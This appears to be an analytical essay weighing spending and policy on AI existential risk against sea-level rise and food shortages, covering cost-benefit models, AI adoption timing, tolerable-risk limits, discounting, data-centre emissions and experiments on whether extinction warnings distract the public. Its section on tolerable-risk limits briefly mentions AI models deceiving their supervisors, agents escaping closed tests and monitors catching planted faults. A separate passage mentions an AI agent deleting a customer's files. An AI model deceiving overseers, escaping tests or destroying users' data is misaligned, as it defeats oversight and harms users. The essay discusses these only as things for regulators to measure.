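The value of an extra dollar depends on the size of the problem, how far extra effort would reduce it (its tractability), and how little other people already spend on it (its neglectedness), so the biggest problem isn't always the best place to spend more money. Neglect matters because people tend to use the best opportunities first. If each doubling of spending removes the same amount of harm, an extra $100 million achieves as much in a field that now receives $100 million as an extra $100 billion does in one that receives $100 billion.

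The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023. Much of that paid for projects and products such as solar farms and electric cars, which investors and buyers wanted partly for reasons other than climate. Public money from abroad to help developing countries adapt to climate change came to only about $26 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme. The World Food Programme expected about $6.4 billion in funding for all its work in 2025, 40% less than the year before.

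Spending on AI safety is almost certainly small compared with climate finance, but there is no reliable total. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars for climate with "a handful of underfunded national AI Safety Institutes", but gives no figure for AI. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, more than a thousand times current spending. The lower figure would put current spending below $290 million. But the post is anonymous, was written with the help of AI and appears to miscalculate the upper figure. AI companies also publish little about what they spend on safety.

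In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tries to work out what a lower risk is worth to people alive today. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

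In Jones's main scenario, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. He then varies his assumptions at random in ten million runs. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP a year, but it is zero in a third of the runs, mostly when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

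These results don't fit Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a benefit of $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. His full ten-year programme would cost about $134,000 per person and bring a benefit of about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of income and the spending in decades of income, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, spending a year's GDP would lower it by 1.25 percentage points, and the benefit of $125,000 per person would exceed the cost. Spending on that scale is therefore justified only if the risk is higher or can be reduced more cheaply. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact right number.

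An easier question is how much a particular programme would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's scenario, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by only about 1 in 8 million, because he assumes that even the best opportunities are expensive. In a small and neglected field, some may be cheap. Officials would still have to judge whether, for example, better security for AI tests could lower the risk by 1 in 3.4 million, but they wouldn't have to know whether the total risk is 0.38% or 3%.

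Some measures against sea-level rise and food shortages also do well on this test. Help given before a drought saves several times its cost if the World Food Programme's figures are roughly right, and dikes around big cities prevent far more damage than they cost. The evidence for these measures is much better than for any AI safety programme, so a cautious donor could reasonably prefer them, although a donor willing to fail nine times out of ten may do more good by funding AI safety.

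### Slowing down to learn

Some decisions are about when to act rather than how much to spend. Waiting is valuable if a mistake can't be undone and people will know more later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to the speed of AI adoption.

In their numerical example, AI starts out as productive as the old technology but improves faster. It has a 20% chance of being seriously harmful, in which case the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. An industry using AI when the harm appears has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If it can't switch back, the damage is one to five times its output, depending on the industry.

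An industry should adopt AI once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. At the start, there is a 20% chance that AI is harmful, a 5% chance each year of a disaster if it is, and a 50% chance of then being stuck with it. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% chance a year of getting stuck with a harmful technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that AI is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Adoption should therefore start in the industries where AI could do the least damage and speed up later. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry.

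If AI raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and with such rapid growth most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. This case for slower adoption holds only if the possible damage is larger than the benefit; if it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

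In this model, companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using AI could slow them down, but a single rate for every industry might not be enough, since AI may be most profitable in the industries where it is most dangerous to society. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could instead keep AI out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough, and allow it elsewhere. A hospital, for example, might be allowed to use AI to schedule appointments now, but to order drugs only much later.

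The recommendation to adopt in stages is more convincing than the figures of 40 or 60 years. The example assumes that AI has no advantage at the start, so even the safest industries have no reason to hurry, and by the model's formula they wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If AI began with a 20% advantage, they would wait only about three. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. If people learn mainly by using it, a ban could keep them ignorant of the danger, and small trials would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions.

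Their model covers adoption and takes the pace of AI development as given, so it only indirectly supports slowing frontier AI development. The value of waiting there depends on what safety researchers would learn in the extra time.

In other models, delay does more harm. Jones found in an earlier paper that people should accept quite large risks from AI if it would also help them live much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell describe a "time of perils", when a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for good protection. Growing quickly might be safer because it would shorten that period. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it adds up to about 5% over 50 years and about 2.5% over 25. But if the risk comes from each new AI model rather than each passing year, building the same models faster doesn't reduce the total risk and leaves less time to test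 them.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This approach is attractive when harm is limited and easy to trace, as when a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, but it fails when a disaster costs more than the company owns. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may lose their chance if they wait too long. It recommends that they build the capacity to govern AI now, which they can do without knowing how fast AI should be adopted.

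Coastal planners face the same choice about timing but have better information. They can build a sea wall high enough for the next few decades, with foundations that could support a higher one, and decide how much to raise it when they know more about the ice sheets. Emissions cuts can't be postponed in the same way, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air for centuries.

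### Limits on tolerable risk

Engineers often work with a fixed limit instead of weighing costs against benefits. Under Dutch law, the chance that a person living behind a dike dies in a flood should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the highest tolerable risk to any member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, in guidance it first wrote for nuclear power stations. Below that limit, operators must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction.

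Dam safety guidelines also require deadlier failures to be less likely. Under a common standard for existing dams, a failure that kills 100 or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 or more at most once in a million years.

If the risk is the same every year, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and a 3% chance is about 1 in 2,600. The lower figure would meet the British limit but not the Dutch one, and the higher figure would meet neither. Extending the dam standard to eight billion deaths would allow extinction at most once in eight trillion years. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies a rate nearly 400 million times higher. No one could show that a technology met such a standard, so it has no practical use as a limit.

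MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) makes a looser comparison, quoting Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, as saying that mature fields such as nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of 10% as intolerable. But by common estimates, the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost more than $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophes in the Delphi study he was discussing. Two such accidents in about 70 years of nuclear power imply a chance of around 13% in any five years. A regulator would refuse a licence to a single reactor with a 10% chance of disaster, but the experts in the study were judging what AI might do across the whole world.

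Tolerability limits work for reactors because engineers can test pumps and valves, estimate how often each fails and calculate how failures could combine. A regulator can then refuse to license a plant whose owner hasn't shown that it is safe enough. Regulators could fairly easily put the same burden of proof on AI developers, instead of leaving the public to prove the danger. But nobody can yet calculate how often a new model will deceive its supervisors, so a limit of one in a million would either amount to a ban or encourage developers to make up a number. Governments could more usefully set limits on things that evaluators can observe, such as whether agents get out of a closed test or whether monitors catch faults that testers have planted.

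### Future generations and unequal harm

Economists usually give less weight to a loss the later it comes. At a discount rate r, a loss t years from now counts as loss / (1 + r)^t today. A flood loss of $1 trillion in 2300 counts as about $65 billion today at a rate of 1%, but only $300 million at 3%. A loss of the same size from AI in ten years counts as more than $700 billion at either rate. Discounting therefore reduces the weight of distant losses from sea-level rise far more than that of nearer losses.

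A common formula for the rate is

r = δ + ηg

where δ (delta) is the discount for time alone, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η again describes how much more a dollar is worth to poorer people. Many philosophers and some economists think δ should be zero, because a death in 2300 is as bad as a death today. If η is 2 and people get 2% richer each year, r is still 4%, since a loss hurts rich descendants less. But this reasoning assumes that they will in fact be richer, which may not be true of people in a drowned delta or after a collapse. Weitzman's fat tails matter here too, since he found that they can outweigh the effect of discounting.

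Counting future people makes extinction look far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Jones adds only one future generation, as large as the present one, which triples the value at stake. In his main scenario, this raises the benefit of spending a year's GDP from $25,000 to $75,000 per person, still a little below the cost. Others count the trillions of people who might live one day. If a trillion people could live, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. The problem with tail risks then returns, because a tiny and uncertain change in probability outweighs almost everything people could do for those alive now.

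These totals also don't show who suffers. Fijians and Bangladeshis have emitted little carbon dioxide but stand to lose homes and farmland to the sea, and families in poor countries go hungry first when grain prices rise. According to MIT Sloan, the Delphi panel thought AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing AI's risks, while users and the general public would suffer most of the harm and could do little to prevent it.

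Counting losses in dollars understates the harm to poor people, because they have fewer dollars to lose. If an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, losing $100 hurts a person who lives on $1,000 a year as much as losing $5,000 hurts a person who lives on $50,000. Weighting losses this way gives higher priority to food aid and to flood defences for poor deltas. It makes less difference to the risk of extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike, although the owners of AI companies receive far more of the profit from taking that risk. The law could require those companies to insure against harm to others, but the largest disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay.

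## Does AI make the climate risks worse, and do the warnings compete for attention?

AI adds a little to global warming, and so to sea-level rise and crop losses, but its emissions are small compared with those of cars, factories and other users of power. So far, it has helped most clearly with these risks by improving weather and flood forecasts. Experiments give little support to the fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about more immediate dangers, though they did not test whether warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change.

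### How much electricity AI uses

AI models run in data centres, which also handle other computing, such as streaming films and processing bank payments. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used figures. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that the centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that in November 2026 the agency projected electricity use of about 1,000 TWh in 2030 and a 70% rise in the centres' carbon dioxide emissions by then.

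The table converts these numbers into shares using world electricity figures from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* and emissions figures from the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The calculation assumes that the world's total emissions from burning fuel stay level until 2030.

| | Now | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' electricity use | 485 TWh (2025) | about 1,000 TWh |
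| Share of world electricity | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Data centres' CO₂ from electricity | 180 million tonnes (2024) | about 300 million tonnes |
| Share of world CO₂ from burning fuel | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The share of emissions is smaller than the share of electricity because most cars, boilers and steel furnaces burn fuel directly. The table leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

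Data centres account for about a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* attributes 75% of the increase from data centres to those designed for AI, whose consumption the IEA expects to triple. These figures imply that AI-focused centres use roughly 200 TWh now and will use nearly 600 TWh in 2030, which is still less than 2% of the world's electricity.

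Comparisons with countries can make this sound much larger. Harlan cites a United Nations University estimate that AI data centres will use three times as much electricity in 2030 as Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh combined, which together have about 650 million people. That ratio reflects how little electricity those people have as much as it reflects AI's demand.

The forecast could be wrong in either direction. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But a request to an AI agent or video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 unlikely. After that the range widens, and IEA staff writing in RiEnergia put emissions at 500 million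 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly.

Emissions also depend on where companies build data centres. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for China's AI centres, while renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union.

### Could the AI race hasten a tipping point?

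Hattiangadi and colleagues consider an AI apocalypse very unlikely, but they warn that the race to build AGI could hasten the "tipping point for catastrophic and irreversible climate change". As evidence, they write that AI's energy demand will reach 3% of global consumption by 2030. The IEA gives the same percentage, but for the share of electricity used by all data centres rather than AI alone. Electricity is about a quarter of the energy people use, so data centres would use less than 1% of all energy.

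One can estimate how much warming this would cause. Suppose data centres emit 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the rapid-growth figure for 2035, in every year from 2027 to 2100. That makes 37 billion tonnes. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the extra warming would be

37 / 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.017°C

The world's fuel use causes about that much warming in a single year. If emissions otherwise stayed at today's level, the world would cross a temperature threshold due in 2100 about a year early, and one due in 2040 about ten weeks early. Scientists don't know the thresholds nearly that precisely. One study's estimates of Greenland's threshold span 0.6°C.

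Government policy affects warming far more than data centres do. According to Down To Earth's *COP31*, the IEA expects about 2.5°C of warming by 2100 if governments carry out the policies they have firmly announced, and 2.9°C if they keep only those already in force. The 0.4°C difference is more than twenty times the warming from data centres in the calculation above.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also say that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 18% before the end of the decade for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe. For carbon dioxide from fuel, that would be a cut of about 6.3 billion tonnes. Data centre growth would offset about 2% of that cut, making the target only slightly harder to reach. Their claim is true in the sense that any extra emissions bring every threshold slightly closer, but it doesn't show that AI's energy use is a greater danger than the dangers they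 dismiss.

The argument is more serious if it includes AI's effect on the rest of the economy. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more things that take energy to make and use. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. If emissions rose in proportion, that would add roughly 350 million to 1.4 billion tonnes a year, possibly several times what data centres emit. But the IEA also estimates that by 2035 AI could save about 3% of the energy that consumers use. Both are projections, so it is not yet clear whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall.

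### What AI has done against climate harm so far

Weather forecasting has the best evidence. A conventional forecast uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while an AI model is trained on decades of weather data. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their model, GraphCast, with the leading European forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast period. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European forecasting centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

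AI did less well at forecasting record-breaking weather, when people most need accurate forecasts. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GraphCast and other AI models on record heat, cold and wind, and the conventional European model still beat them. This is a serious weakness for protecting harvests, because the heat that ruins several breadbaskets at once may well be unlike any in the models' training data.

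Forecasts are useful only if people act on them, and farmers did so in a trial in the Indian state of Telangana. Fiona Burlig and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 250 villages would receive an early forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who learned that the season would be worse than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on things like seed and fertiliser. Farmers would presumably respond the same way to an AI forecast that proved as reliable, though the one in this trial did not come from one of the new AI models.

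In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. In telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. This is weaker evidence than the Telangana trial, because the surveys had no comparison group and some farmers would have changed their plans anyway. The surveys also don't show whether anyone harvested more.

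Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024) that their AI model predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system identified them on the day. Such forecasts could help most in poor countries, where many rivers have no gauges. The study measured the forecasts' accuracy but not whether they saved lives, and it didn't cover the storm surges that rising seas make worse. People who are warned also need somewhere to go, as they did when Cyclone Amphan struck Bangladesh.

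Most of the evidence for AI in energy systems describes potential benefits rather than measured ones. Sustainability Magazine's *IEA* repeats claims that AI can cut power failures by 30% to 50% and that AI control of heating and cooling could save 300 TWh a year. That saving would offset about three-quarters of the extra electricity that AI centres will need by 2030. In a rare live test, Jerry Luo and colleagues (2022) let an AI system control the cooling of two commercial sites and measured energy savings of 9% and 13%. Two sites are too few to show how much AI would save in buildings worldwide. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting such tools much more slowly than technology companies are building data centres. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

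Hardly any of these benefits depend on frontier models. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train a frontier model. A government could slow the development of frontier models and still keep these forecasts, as it could with existing medical software.

### How the risks could make one another worse

The 38 million text messages also created a new risk. If the forecast is wrong, millions of farmers who trust it could sow in the wrong week of the same season, just as hospitals that share one AI model can fail together. Sending several independent forecasts, and saying honestly how uncertain each one is, would reduce that risk.

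The food supply has a similar weakness because a few companies process and move much of what people eat. In 2021 a cyberattack on JBS, the world's largest meat company, stopped work at plants that handle about a fifth of American beef. The company recovered within days and paid the attackers a ransom of $11 million. If such companies hand ordering, storage and transport to a few shared AI systems, a fault or an attack could interrupt far more of the supply. The harm would be greatest in a year when harvests had already failed.

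Hot weather strains the electricity supply that AI and food storage both need, because air conditioners, cold stores and data centres all need the most power during a heatwave. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that cooling will account for 40% of the growth in the useful energy people consume over the next decade. Crellin (2026), in *Global power demand to accelerate in 2026 and 2027, IEA says*, reports that the IEA warned in July that a strong El Niño makes the strain on electricity worse.

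Climate shocks could also weaken the institutions that have to govern AI. A government paying for flood repairs and bread subsidies has less to spend on hiring people who can inspect AI companies. Food export bans like those of 2007–08 would make governments trust one another less, including on AI. These effects are plausible but speculative, and a shared crisis could instead push governments to cooperate.

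### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* joined critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Its editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

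Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

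The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the smaller rise could be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference close to the usual limit for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result, and the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. The evidence counts against a large distraction effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

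It also comes from people who read a few headlines once and answered immediately. Months of front-page coverage, like that of autumn 2026, might have a different effect. A person can also rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but front-page space and parliamentary time are limited. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests treating claims of distraction as false in general, which is more than these experiments can support.

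Warnings about human extinction may not win much lasting support, even for action on AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaign groups, so they know the problem well but also have a strategy to promote.

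### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

According to a broader psychological theory, the "finite pool of worry", growing concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber used it in 2006 to help explain why global warming frightened so few people. She cited a study of Argentine farmers whose concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the first wave of deaths. If worry were strictly limited, concern about climate change should have dropped sharply, but they found little sign that it had. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) compared surveys with social media posts and found that people who worried more about Covid-19 also tended to worry more about the climate, but public attention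 to climate change fell while the pandemic dominated the news.

That distinction probably applies to AI, since a voter may remain worried about floods while hearing and talking about them less. But a pandemic closes schools and fills hospitals, and AI has done nothing comparable, so its effect on attention could be much smaller. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their main article reports neither the answers nor any result about climate change. A direct test would be to show some participants stories about AI and extinction, then ask all participants to divide a fixed budget between AI safety, sea walls and food aid.

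### Agendas and money in 2026

In September, Harlan reported that some climate campaigners feared being ignored at the UN. Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety in Washington that week, but probably not climate change. This is weak evidence that AI is taking attention away from it, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and would have been unlikely to raise it even without AI.

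Climate diplomats also began discussing AI. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the industry power-hungry and told it to align its plans with efforts to limit warming. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, put AI's growing energy use on the agenda of COP31, the UN climate conference in November. The conference failed to adopt a target of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. India had declined to endorse the idea, citing fairness and a need for financial support.

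The warnings also don't explain the shortage of money for food aid, since the 2025 cuts came before the warnings multiplied in the summer of 2026. Some influential people have turned their attention to AI. Bill Gates, who has funded climate work for years, published a long essay on AI's dangers in August, though this doesn't show where his money will go.

AI competes most visibly with climate goals inside technology companies, where the race for customers matters more than the warnings. In 2020 Google planned to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030, and Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by the same year. Both companies' emissions are still rising. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to grow by another 75% in 2026. Much of the money goes on data centres, which need transformers and grid connections, as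 do wind farms and car chargers.
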